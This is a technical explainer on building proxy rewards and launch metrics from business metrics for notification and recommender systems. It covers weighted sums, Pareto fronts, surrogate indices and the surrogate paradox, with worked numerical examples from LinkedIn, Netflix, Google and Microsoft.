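# Choosing a proxy reward from business metrics: weighted sums, Pareto fronts and over-optimisation

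## What a proxy reward is and why companies build one from metrics

A proxy reward is a number that an organisation trains a learning system to maximise in place of a goal it cannot measure. In consumer software the number is usually a weighted sum. Engineers take several quantities the company already records, such as visits, clicks and message costs, multiply each by a chosen weight and add up the results. Recommendation feeds, notification senders, login flows and chat models can all use rewards of this kind. The hard part is choosing what to count and how heavily, and knowing when a higher total no longer means a better product.

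Notifications show why a company would build a proxy reward from metrics. Each time a colleague posts or a job opens up, the software behind a professional network such as LinkedIn has to decide whether to send a user a notification. The goal, meaning what the company and its users want, is something like people being well served for years. Nobody can observe that when the system is deciding about one message. But the company can observe metrics, which are numbers computed from logged behaviour or costs, such as whether the user tapped the notification, whether they visited the site later, and how many messages went out.

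Most technology companies treat one metric as their best measure of long-term success and call it the north star metric. User retention is a common choice. It is closer to the goal than clicks are, but it is still not the goal, because people can open an app every day and regret it. It is also hard to connect to any single decision. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) points out that a visit may follow from a sequence of notifications, so there is no obvious way to credit one of them. Meta (2022) makes the same point about daily active users, the number of people who use a product on a given day.

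Time is the other obstacle. Companies judge product changes with A/B tests, experiments that assign users at random to two versions and compare their metrics. The treatment effect is the change in a metric that the new version causes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants all agreed that platforms care most about outcomes over quarters or years, and that it would be infeasible to run ordinary experiments long enough to see those outcomes. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Companies therefore judge changes by a proxy metric, a faster or less noisy metric that stands in for the north star.

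A change's short-term effect can be the opposite of its long-term effect. In a post reproduced in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Facebook's analytics team describes an experiment that sent some users only a few, highly relevant notifications. Usage fell at first, but over the year that the experiment ran, it gradually recovered until these users were on Facebook more than those who got the normal volume. After a two-week test, the team would have wrongly concluded that sending fewer notifications reduces usage. Most participants in the workshop thought such reversals uncommon, and they suspected that the published literature overstates them because reversals make better stories.

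### The weighted sum

A policy is a rule, often a learned one, that picks an action for each user or situation. In the notification case the actions are to send or not to send. To train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward, engineers have to supply a single number after every decision. The usual formula is

r = w₁·m₁ + w₂·m₂ + … + wₖ·mₖ

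where each m is the value of a metric after the decision and each w is the weight on that metric. The technical literature calls this linear scalarisation.

LinkedIn's version has three terms. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count the user's site visits before the next decision, add a click on the notification if there is one, and charge a cost of −1 for every notification sent. Take invented weights of 1 for a visit, 0.5 for a click and 0.3 for the cost. Suppose a certain user would make 0.40 visits on average without the notification and 0.55 with it, and would click on it with probability 0.20. The expected rewards are then

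send: 1 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.35

do not send: 1 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.40

and the better action is to leave the user alone. If the company lowers the cost weight to 0.2, sending scores 0.45 and the phone buzzes. Nothing about the user has changed. The weights are exchange rates: in the first case a visit is worth a little over three notifications, in the second it is worth five.

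The reward needs a cost term because, with benefits alone, nothing would discourage a system from sending another message whenever doing so could earn another click. Prabhakar and colleagues rule out a single positive reward because it would trivially do badly on their guardrail metrics, which may not worsen beyond a set limit however much the reward rises. They also tried four weights on predicted visits, training ten policies at each. As the weight rose, the policies sent more notifications to get more visits, much as the arithmetic above would suggest.

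The trained policy maximises a sum of rewards over the current decision and those that follow, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. A notification that irritates someone into visiting less tomorrow therefore lowers this sum. However, LinkedIn trained on one week of logged data, and irritation that takes months to build up will leave little trace in it.

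*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a newer system that takes the same approach. It handles hundreds of candidate notifications per user for millions of users, and combines several rewards for engagement with a penalty on notification volume.

### Three places where weights occur

Discussions of "the weights" can be confusing because a company may have different weights, serving different purposes, in its training reward, its ranking formula and its criterion for launching a change.

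The weights in a training reward multiply the outcomes that followed each logged decision, or predictions of those outcomes. Training builds the weights into the policy, so trying different weights requires training another policy. LinkedIn trains several policies in parallel, each with different weights, and compares the results.

A ranking formula combines predictions at the moment of use. For example, in LinkedIn's earlier notification system, one model predicted visits and another predicted clicks. The system sent the notification if predicted visits plus β times predicted clicks exceeded a threshold. Engineers could change β without retraining either model.

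The best-documented public example is the feed of X, formerly Twitter, which published its ranking code in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, and that rare actions need large weights to have any influence on the score. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.2% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the link adds 0.04. The weights therefore do not mean that one copied link is worth 40 likes. A widely repeated claim that one report of a post cancels 468 likes also ignores these probabilities, because it comes from dividing the report weight of 234 by 0.5.

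The August weights are already out of date. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who follows the code releases, reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" changed in four steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72 around the start of December. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted about an earlier release that platforms often adjust such weights.

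The launch criterion is used after an A/B test to decide whether everyone should get the new version. Its weights multiply treatment effects measured across all the users in the test. Sigerson and colleagues call a single metric that decides the overall success of a change an overall evaluation criterion. Netflix drew on past experiments to build a proxy metric for this purpose as a linear combination of other metrics, and had computed it for 257 A/B tests when *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) appeared. The workshop participants added that launch decisions also depend on costs and benefits that the metrics do not capture.

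Weights chosen for one use do not carry over to another. X's weight of 5 on replies applies to the chance that one viewer will reply to one post. In a launch criterion, it would multiply the percentage change in replies across a whole population, and there is no reason to expect 5 to be the right weight for that.

### Dominated options and the Pareto front

A launch decision doesn't require weights when the new policy improves every metric. When LinkedIn tested its new policy against the old system, sessions (separate visits to the site) rose by 0.24% and weekly active users by 0.18%, while the number of notifications fell by 1.73% and the rate at which people clicked on them rose by 2.26%. All four changes were improvements, so the new policy would have scored higher under any positive weights.

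One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The LinkedIn test also included a version of the policy trained without a penalty that discourages over-optimistic estimates for actions poorly covered by the logged data. Compared with the old system, this version sent 7.72% more notifications, had 0.69% fewer weekly active users and a 7.79% lower click rate, and made no significant difference to sessions. The old system therefore dominated it on these metrics and was the better choice whatever priority each metric was given.

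Most choices are less clear. Here are four invented notification policies:

| Policy | Notifications per user per week | Visits per user per week |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.0 |
| B | 5 | 3.6 |
| C | 6 | 3.4 |
| D | 10 | 3.8 |

Policy B dominates C because it gets more visits from fewer notifications. No other policy dominates A, B or D, so these three form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other available option dominates. A better training method might produce a new policy that beats B on both metrics, and B would then no longer be on the front.

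We can rule out C from the data alone, but to choose among A, B and D, someone has to decide how much a visit is worth relative to a notification. If we add 1 for each visit and subtract 0.1 for each notification, A scores 2.8, B scores 3.1 and D scores 2.8, so B scores highest. If we subtract only 0.02 for each notification, the scores are 2.96, 3.50 and 3.60, and D scores highest. Any set of positive weights that produces a single winner here selects an option on the Pareto front. However, some fronts are shaped so that they contain options no weighted sum will select.

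The table shows a front of policies, which trades engagement against cost. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) construct a front of proxy metrics instead. Each point on it is a way of weighting several metrics into one proxy, and the trade-off is between sensitivity and directionality. Sensitivity is how often a metric shows a statistically significant effect in experiments, and directionality is how well its short-term movement agrees with the long-term movement of the north star. Across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, they found that the most sensitive metrics tended to have the lowest directionality. Choosing a point on their front selects a metric for evaluating policies, but doesn't determine how many notifications to send.

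### The whole loop

In practice, companies repeat these steps. *Looper* (Markov, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an internal Meta platform that manages this cycle for ordinary product teams. In 2021 the platform hosted between 440 and 1,000 models at a time, making four to six million decisions per second.

A team starts with a proxy task, something that its logs record and a model can predict reasonably well, such as whether a user will click on a page and how they will rate it. The platform logs what it knew at each decision, joins that record to what the user did next, and trains a model on the pairs. A decision policy then turns the predictions into an action. The example in the paper scores each candidate page x as

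value(x) = click(x) + 2·log(rating(x))

and ranks pages by the result. The weight of 2 does more than it may appear to. With natural logarithms, a page with a predicted rating of 4 gains about 1.39 points over one with a predicted rating of 2, which is more than any difference in click probability could make up.

The team then runs an A/B test on the product metrics it cares about. The test is necessary because a model can predict clicks accurately from correlations in the logs without its decisions causing any improvement. If the results are poor, the team adjusts the configuration, including the weights, and tests again. Each test takes weeks and affects many people, so the team can't run many. Looper uses Bayesian optimisation, a method that chooses the next settings to test based on the results so far.

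Markov and colleagues found that improving a state-of-the-art model's loss function (its training measure of prediction error) by 1% often brings no long-term gain for the product, whereas tuning the parameters of the decision policy usually helps. They base this on their experience running the platform and don't give a count of cases, but it makes sense. For example, a system might load a screen in advance if the user seems likely to open it. Making the predicted probability slightly more accurate changes few of the system's decisions, but lowering the threshold for loading from 50% to 30% may change many. The right threshold depends on how bad a wasted download is compared with a delay.

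Models still matter despite this finding. Markov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that scores 55% at telling positive cases from negative ones, where guessing would score 50%. Raising that score to 60% can matter a lot when each point saves money, as in payment processing, while going from 90% to 95% may do little if the bottleneck is elsewhere. Tuning can also involve trade-offs. During a shortage of server capacity, one team at Meta accepted a slight decline in a product metric in exchange for a 50% saving in resources.

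Each turn of the loop can also make the metrics less reliable. According to Goodhart's law, a measure used as a target can stop measuring what it did before. This can happen in several ways, and a participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues held described a simple one. A team finds that in past experiments engagement at 7 days correlated with engagement at 60 days. It then raises the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, and the figure no longer predicts 60-day engagement well.

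## Choosing which metrics go into the reward

Companies record far more metrics than they could sensibly reward, and a metric whose definition sounds reasonable can still misjudge ordinary use. Suppose a search engine counts a query as successful if the user clicks on a result and stays on that page for more than 30 seconds. *Measuring Metrics* (2016), by Dmitriev and Wu, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, points out that this definition fits many searches but not all. Someone who looks up the time in Rome and reads the answer at the top of the results page never clicks, so the query counts as a failure. A feature that answered more questions on the results page would help users but lower the metric.

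A metric is a good candidate for the reward only if the company can measure it soon after a decision, the decision has a traceable effect on it, that effect stands out from the noise, and raising the metric tends to raise the north star as well. Few metrics meet all four conditions. The proportion of people active in a given month fails the first, because a team would have to run an A/B test for months to compute it. Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* suggests using days active per user instead.

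Sessions per user did worst of the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared with human judgements of past changes, even though it is available quickly and people who keep returning to a search engine presumably find it useful. Dmitriev and Wu explain that if people need to search the web a fixed amount, sessions can rise only when users switch from a rival, and few changes make many people do that during a short experiment.

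A training reward has to meet a stricter standard than an A/B test metric, because a learning system has to assign credit to individual decisions, not just to a new version of the product as a whole.

### Measuring sensitivity and directionality

A company can estimate how sensitive a metric is, and how well it agrees with the north star, from past experiments. Zito and colleagues express each result as a percentage difference between the treatment and control groups, then divide the average difference by its standard error to get a test statistic t. For metric m over J experiments, the binary sensitivity is

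BS(m) = (1/J) · Σⱼ 1(|tⱼₘ| > τ)

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and τ is the threshold for statistical significance, about 2 at the usual 5% level. A metric that moved significantly in 45 of 300 experiments therefore scores 0.15. A metric that none of the changes affected would still score about 0.05, because one test in twenty comes out significant by chance.

For directionality, they use the correlation across experiments between Xⱼₘ, the short-term effect on the metric, and Yⱼ, the long-term effect on the north star:

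Cor(m) = Σⱼ (Yⱼ − Ȳ)(Xⱼₘ − X̄ₘ) / √[Σⱼ (Yⱼ − Ȳ)² · Σⱼ (Xⱼₘ − X̄ₘ)²]

Bars denote averages over all the experiments. A value near 1 means that changes that raised the metric more also tended to raise the north star more.

Zito and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, used these scores to compare 70 metrics and showed that the more sensitive ones tended to have lower directionality. The short-term value of the north star itself had the lowest sensitivity of all 70 and the highest correlation with the north star's long-term value. Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of workshop participants, who agreed that this metric is often hard to beat for judging launches. But it works badly for rare events such as travel bookings, and it doesn't solve the problem of crediting single decisions in a training reward.

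Bing's experience suggests one reason for the inverse relation. It is fairly easy to shift clicks from one part of a page to another and much harder to get people to click more overall, so the click rate on web results was more sensitive than the click rate on the whole page. Dmitriev and Wu warn that teams are tempted to celebrate when people use their feature more, even though the extra clicks have usually just moved from other parts of the page.

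Redefining a metric can sometimes improve both its sensitivity and its agreement with human judgements. Bing had measured users' effort by the time to their first click. Dmitriev and Wu instead measured the time to the first long click, after which the user stays away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds. Sensitivity almost doubled, and agreements with human judgements tripled with no increase in disagreements. The judgements came from a panel of analysts who reviewed past experiments with the people who had run them and decided whether each change had been good for users, drawing on user studies and feedback as well as metrics. This process is slow, but it avoids judging new metrics by the old ones alone.

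Google's correlations also need careful interpretation. In the 300 experiments that Zito and colleagues used to build their proxy, "long-term" meant the average number of daily active users in the last week of a 30-day experiment. Shared noise can distort the correlations too. If the treatment group happens to contain slightly keener users, both the proxy and the north star will look better even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe placebo experiments, made by randomly reshuffling which users count as treated. There are no real effects in these experiments, but the estimated effects on different metrics still appear strongly related. Larger experiments reduce this problem.

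### Why correlation between users is not enough

Few companies have run many long experiments, but most have plenty of logs that show what loyal users do. Rewarding a system for getting everyone to do the same things may not make them loyal. For example, people with more free time watch more videos this week and are also more likely to still be users in six months. Persuading a busy person to watch another video doesn't give them more free time, so it may not make them more likely to stay.

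Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora that varied the number of adverts. Researchers compared the measured effects with estimates from a range of statistical methods that use observational data. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

Medical researchers faced this problem earlier, because they often can't wait to see whether a treatment prolongs life. They use a surrogate, an early measurement such as tumour size that stands in for the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write essentially as

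W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W records whether a person received the treatment, Y is the long-term outcome, S is the surrogate or set of surrogates, and X is what researchers knew about the person before the treatment. The condition requires W and Y to be independent once we know S and X. For a video app, two similar people who both watched four videos this week must be equally likely to stay, whichever version of the app they had. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits this condition into two requirements. The whole effect of the treatment must pass through the surrogates, and nothing unobserved, such as free time, may influence both the surrogates and the outcome.

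A single metric rarely captures everything that a change does. Athey and colleagues therefore combine several into a surrogate index, the expected long-term outcome given the surrogates and the person's characteristics:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

A company estimates this function from historical data in which it has seen both the short-term metrics and the outcome. It then predicts the outcome for each user in a new, short experiment and compares the average prediction in the two groups. In a linear model, this comes down to

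estimated long-term effect = b₁·Δ₁ + b₂·Δ₂ + … + bₖ·Δₖ

where each Δ is the treatment effect on one short-term metric and each b is that metric's coefficient in a regression of the long-term outcome. So the index is a weighted sum of metrics whose weights come from data. For the estimate to be right, the experiment must assign treatment randomly (or as good as randomly), Prentice's condition must hold, and the relation between surrogates and outcome must be the same in the historical data as in the new experiment.

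Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme that had tracked participants for nine years. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and built an index from data at three others. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare were enough to get close to the measured long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. They could check the surrogacy condition only because they had the hidden results. Without those, neither dataset contained the treatment, the surrogates and the outcome together.

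Results from products are encouraging, but a high agreement rate can overstate how accurate the surrogate index is. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with two-month results at Netflix and found that they agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time. However, about 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. If Netflix had launched every change with a significantly positive index, the two-month results would have supported 79% of those launches, and Netflix would have launched 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported.

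The choice of surrogate also affects what a trained policy learns. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested policies meant to maximise revenue over 18 months. A policy trained directly on the first six months' revenue did not detectably outperform the existing policy, but one trained on a surrogate index did.

### The surrogate paradox

When Prentice's condition fails, a surrogate may get even the sign of an effect wrong. Suppose a video app starts playing the next video automatically. Its users fall into three groups of equal size, and these invented figures show how many videos they watch per week and how many of them are still using the app six months later:

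| Users | Videos, old version | Still active, old version | Videos, autoplay | Still active, autoplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little free time | 2 | 40% | 4 | 36% |
| Some free time | 4 | 60% | 6 | 56% |
| Lots of free time | 6 | 80% | 8 | 76% |
| Average | 4 | 60% | 6 | 56% |

In both versions, each extra video watched per week is associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of staying. Autoplay raises average viewing by two videos a week, so an index fitted to the old logs predicts that retention will rise from 60% to 80%, but it falls to 56%. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises a proxy that is positively related to the outcome but lowers the outcome itself.

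In this example, free time explains the whole relation between viewing and staying, so the extra videos don't improve retention, and annoyance at autoplay lowers it by four points. Prentice's condition fails because, among people who watch four videos a week, 60% stay under the old version and 36% under autoplay.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a real and much more serious case. A drug was approved because it reduced irregular heart rhythms, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

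Before rewarding a metric, a team can ask whether the system might raise it in a way that harms users by another route, as autoplay does, and whether something else might explain the metric's correlation with long-term success. It should also ask whose behaviour would change. A system could get more clicks from devoted users, who would have stayed anyway, while driving away occasional users. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed versions of these questions, as *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recounts, and answering them takes judgement. In products, the workshop participants recommended extra care with changes to content quality, pricing, and aggressive attempts to make money from games, because short-term and long-term effects are more likely to have opposite signs there.

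### Google's search for early signs of frequent visits

Teams can still use logs to find candidate metrics if they then test those metrics in an experiment. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, did this for a Google platform with billions of users. They divided 20 weeks of logs into two-week periods and studied two million people who at first visited rarely. Only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors by the end. In a longer stretch of data, the median time to become one was 14 weeks. A recommender rewarded only for this outcome would seldom receive a reward, and would receive it long after making the recommendations that helped.

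The researchers measured how varied people's viewing was, how often they repeated or finished items, and how soon they returned to different pages. Several of these behaviours changed greatly as people visited more. For example, the share of a person's topics that they came back to repeatedly rose from 15.3% to 46.9%. But visiting often could itself cause such changes, so the researchers used only behaviour from the first four weeks to predict which initially infrequent visitors would be visiting frequently months later.

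Their model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Given one person who later became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people who had consumed similar numbers of items at the start, it was correct between 57% and 63% of the time. The variety of topics a person watched and the time between their visits to the home page were consistently among the best predictors.

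Wang and colleagues built each one into the reward as a multiplier. They measured variety by entropy, D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a person's viewing that went to topic i. If a person watched a recommended item, the new reward was

R = R₀ · exp[5 · (D_after − D_before)]

where R₀ is the original reward. Take someone who has watched nine cooking videos and nothing else, and assume that each video has a single topic. A tenth cooking video leaves the entropy at 0 and the reward unchanged. A chess video raises the entropy to about 0.33 and multiplies the reward by about 5. Recommending chess earns nothing if the person ignores it, which is an advantage over adding a separate bonus for showing varied topics.

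The home-page version multiplied the reward by 11 if the person returned to the home page within a set time and watched something properly. Wang and colleagues tried several bonus sizes before choosing this one.

In live A/B tests, both rewards beat the existing recommender. The variety reward increased a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visits, and the improvement grew during the experiment. The home-page reward increased the number of satisfying views, and it increased visits, mainly among people who had visited rarely. These tests are much stronger evidence than the predictions because they measured what people did when the recommendations changed. However, the variety test relied on a proxy for long-term visits.

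### Reward engineering at Netflix

Netflix's north star is retention, whether members keep their subscriptions. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, consider it impractical to optimise retention alone. They instead train the recommender on a proxy reward computed from what a member does with each recommended title, such as

r(user, item) = f(play, complete, thumb)

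where "thumb" is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The simplest version gives 1 for a play and 0 otherwise. They call this a strong baseline, but pushing it too far can promote clickbait. Netflix refines the reward by forming a hypothesis about which behaviour indicates satisfaction, writing a new reward, training a policy on it and running an A/B test. The reward can use information that didn't exist when the system made its recommendation, including whether the member eventually finished the series.

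Netflix may have to wait weeks to learn whether a member finishes a series. Suppose that starting a series adds 1 to the reward and finishing it adds another 3 (these weights are invented), and that a member watches two of a series' ten episodes on the first evening. If Netflix waits to see whether they finish, the policy will be out of date, which is especially bad for recommending new titles. If it counts only what has happened so far, the reward is 1, and every long series will look worse than it is.

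Netflix predicts the missing feedback. If a separate model predicts a 40% chance that the member will finish the series, the reward is 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, and the prediction becomes more accurate as the member watches more. The same method fills in ratings that members never give. Pan and colleagues accept that Netflix could write the reward directly as a function of early behaviour, since the prediction uses only that, but they argue that people can reason about "finished the series" far more easily than about a complicated formula for viewing patterns.

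*Impatient Bandits* (2025) also handles delay, using a model that estimates the eventual reward and updates the estimate as each early signal arrives. In an A/B test on a recommendation system with hundreds of millions of users, this worked better than using short-term proxies or waiting for the full reward.

Predicting delayed feedback doesn't correct a badly chosen reward. Netflix often found that a model that did better on historical data had flat or negative results in an A/B test. Pan and colleagues say this usually happens when the proxy reward doesn't fully match long-term satisfaction, so the new model earns more reward while members end up less satisfied. Netflix then adjusts the reward and tests again. Pan and colleagues say that predicting delayed feedback has worked for Netflix, but they give no figures for the improvement.

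Netflix still uses proxies of this kind in a newer recommender built on a large language model. According to *GenRec* (2026), reward models estimate how strongly each short-term engagement relates to long-term outcomes, and training gives more weight to engagements with higher scores.

### Rates, caps, units and signs

Once a team has chosen what to measure, it has to choose a formula, and two formulas for the same thing can give opposite results. When people in Google's study started visiting more often, they watched more topics in total but fewer topics per item. Both are reasonable measures of variety, but rewarding one would encourage different recommendations than rewarding the other.

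Rates tend to be more sensitive than counts. At Bing, queries per session detected changes more often than queries per user, because a few people make a huge number of queries during an experiment and add a lot of noise. But a rate can also rise because its denominator falls. A notification system could achieve an excellent click rate by sending each user only the one message a year they are most likely to click. Microsoft recommends tracking clicks and impressions separately, since a higher click-through rate may be a bad sign if impressions have fallen.

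Capping is another way to stop a few extreme users from dominating a metric. Dmitriev and Wu cite a finding that capping revenue at $10 per user let experiments detect changes 30% smaller with the same number of users. Pinterest uses a cap of one saved post in a system that adjusts the weights in its feed's ranking formula. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, define the reward for saved posts as min(n, 1), where n is the number of posts a user saves from one request for the feed. The cap makes learning more stable, but it also reflects a decision about what users value, because showing someone a second post worth saving adds nothing to the reward.

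A weight means little unless the unit of its metric is known. A weight of 0.1 per minute watched is the same as 6 per hour, so switching from minutes to hours without changing the weight shrinks that metric's contribution to the reward by a factor of 60. Zito and colleagues compare experiments using percentage changes, which put visits and minutes on a common scale. But a 1% increase in daily visits may still matter far more than a 1% increase in shares.

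Metrics that ought to go down, such as complaints, are usually multiplied by −1 so that higher is always better, as in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026). But the right direction may not be obvious. Dmitriev and Wu checked search engine metrics against human judgements and found that changes which helped users tended to reduce queries per user, because people found what they wanted without rephrasing their searches. A rise in queries could therefore be mistaken for a sign that people like the search engine. Clicks on adverts also tended to fall when the product improved, since worse search results make adverts more attractive.

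Some important metrics are better kept out of the reward and used as guardrails. Microsoft finds that in a mature product, days active and sessions per user are hard to raise in a short time but can easily fall, which makes them good for detecting damage but poor indicators of success.

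## Setting the weights from past experiments

A company that has run hundreds of A/B tests can use them as training data for the weights. Each test is one example, pairing its short-term effects on the candidate metrics with its effect on the north star. The company then looks for weights that would have made the weighted sum a good guide to the north star in those tests.

The surrogate index also takes its weights from data, but it relies on differences between users, which hidden causes such as free time can distort. Past experiments avoid that problem because they record what happened when the company changed something, but they provide far fewer examples. Three hundred tests give only 300 examples, even if they cover hundreds of millions of people, so weights fitted to every metric the company records would mostly reflect noise.

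Researchers at Google, Netflix and ShareChat developed the methods below to judge A/B tests. Reusing the resulting weights in a training reward is riskier than using them to judge tests.

### Searching for a balance of sensitivity and agreement

More sensitive metrics tend to correlate less with the north star, so Zito and colleagues look for combinations that do well on both sensitivity and correlation. They reverse the sign of metrics that should fall, then require the weights to be at least 0 and add up to 1. The proxy's effect in an experiment is the weighted sum of the percentage effects on the metrics. Each choice of weights gives a proxy with its own sensitivity and correlation with the north star, and they aim to find the Pareto front for these two scores.

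The simplest way to do this is a random search:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 as the weight for each metric.
2. Compute the resulting proxy's effect in every past experiment.
3. Calculate the proxy's sensitivity and its correlation with the north star.
4. If no saved set of weights dominates the new one, save it and delete any that it dominates.
5. Repeat, in this case 4,000 times for each metric in the sum.

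Drawing weights at random works about as well as anything else with five metrics, but with 15 it misses the ends of the Pareto front, possibly because the best weights there may put most of the total on a single metric. With five metrics, one random draw in 24 gives more than half of the total to one metric. With 15, that happens about once in 87 billion draws, so 60,000 draws will almost certainly not produce it.

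In the second algorithm, Zito and colleagues divide the range of sensitivity into 14 bins, from 0 up to the sensitivity of the most sensitive single metric. Within each bin they search for the weights with the highest correlation, rejecting any whose sensitivity falls outside the bin, which gives one candidate proxy per bin. The solver repeatedly divides the space of possible weights into boxes and concentrates on the promising ones. It doesn't require the slope of the function, which helps because sensitivity is a count of significant experiments and so changes in jumps. This algorithm takes longer than random search but finds better weights when there are many metrics, particularly at high sensitivity.

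A team still has to pick one proxy from the front. Zito and colleagues use a proxy score to help with this, and illustrate it with 1,000 simulated experiments:

| | North star fell | No significant change in north star | North star rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy fell | 34 | 203 | 3 |
| No significant change in proxy | 15 | 571 | 5 |
| Proxy rose | 0 | 93 | 76 |

The score is the number of agreements minus the number of contradictions, divided by the number of experiments in which the north star moved significantly. Here that is (34 + 76 − 3) / 133, or about 0.80. The score excludes the 296 experiments in which only the proxy moved. Some of those may be real improvements too small to detect in the north star, and others may be changes that affected nothing the company cares about.

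Zito and colleagues fitted their proxy to the 300 thirty-day experiments, with daily active users as the north star, then checked it on more than 500 related experiments from the following six months. The proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star moved significantly, the proxy did too 72% of the time, compared with 41% for the short-term north star. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term north star in these experiments, and it did so in less than 1% of cases in other analyses.

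This is a good test because the later experiments weren't used to set the weights. But the comparison covers only experiments in which the north star clearly moved. For the rest, Zito and colleagues could show only that the north star's estimated effect was, on average, in the same direction as the proxy's. They also found some launches with small negative effects by using holdbacks, which are groups of users kept on the old version for months.

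Zito and colleagues also traced how the weights change along the front, using three metrics. At the end with the highest correlation, much of the weight is on the short-term north star. Towards the sensitive end, the weight moves to metrics close to the feature being changed, such as whether someone watched a satisfying video from the home page. The proxy with the highest score was nearer the sensitive end, although they don't know whether this would be true for other sets of experiments. They advise teams to try larger or longer experiments before building a proxy, because a better experiment may let them use the north star directly.

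### Allowing for the size of the experiment

Zito and colleagues produce a fixed set of weights. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best weights depend on how many users the next test will have.

Let N be the true long-term effect of a change on the north star and P its true effect on the proxy. When a team makes a decision, it observes neither N nor P, only an estimate P̂ = P + e, where e is noise from the random assignment of users to groups. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore judge a proxy's usefulness by the correlation between P̂ and N, which they call proxy quality.

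The noise has nothing to do with the true effects, so it doesn't change the covariance: Cov(N, P̂) = Cov(N, P). It does add to the variance: Var(P̂) = Var(P) + Var(e). Putting these into the definition of a correlation gives

quality = Cov(N, P) / √[Var(N) · (Var(P) + Var(e))]

= corr(N, P) / √[1 + Var(e)/Var(P)]

The numerator measures how well the true effects agree. The fraction under the square root is the noise ratio, which compares the noise in one test with how much the true effects on the proxy vary between tests. An insensitive metric has a high noise ratio.

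Take two invented metrics. Metric A has a correlation of 0.9 with the north star but a noise ratio of 8. Metric B has a correlation of only 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.5. Their qualities are

A: 0.9 / √(1 + 8) = 0.30

B: 0.5 / √(1 + 0.5) = 0.41

so B is the better proxy. With ten times as many users, the variance of the noise falls to a tenth, and

A: 0.9 / √(1 + 0.8) = 0.67

B: 0.5 / √(1 + 0.05) = 0.49

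and A is better. The two are equally good when the test has about 2.8 times its original number of users.

If true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the proxy's estimated effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect with probability 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π. This is 60% for A and 63% for B in the smaller test, and 73% for A and 66% for B in the larger one.

#### Combining several metrics

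For a weighted sum, the formula becomes

quality ∝ wᵀc / √[wᵀ(S + E)w]

where w is the list of weights and c holds the covariance of each metric's true effects with those of the north star. S is the covariance matrix of the metrics' true effects, and E is the covariance matrix of the noise. Finance has a formula of the same form, the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return on a portfolio of investments by its volatility. Agreement with the north star corresponds to the return, and variability corresponds to the risk. An investor gains little by buying two shares that always move together, and for the same reason the best weights don't put a lot on two metrics that largely duplicate each other. Standard software for portfolio problems can find the weights quickly.

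Suppose, in the same example, that the true effects on A and B vary equally between experiments and have a correlation of 0.45 with each other, and that their noise is unrelated. In the smaller test, the best proxy puts 22% of the weight on A and 78% on B, and its quality is 0.48, better than either metric alone. With ten times as many users, the best proxy puts 59% on A and 41% on B, and its quality rises to 0.73. The weights change a great deal even though each metric's relationship to the north star stays the same.

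#### Removing the noise from past experiments

The formula uses the covariances of true effects, but past tests provide only estimates of those effects. Correlating the estimates can be badly misleading because their noise is correlated across metrics.

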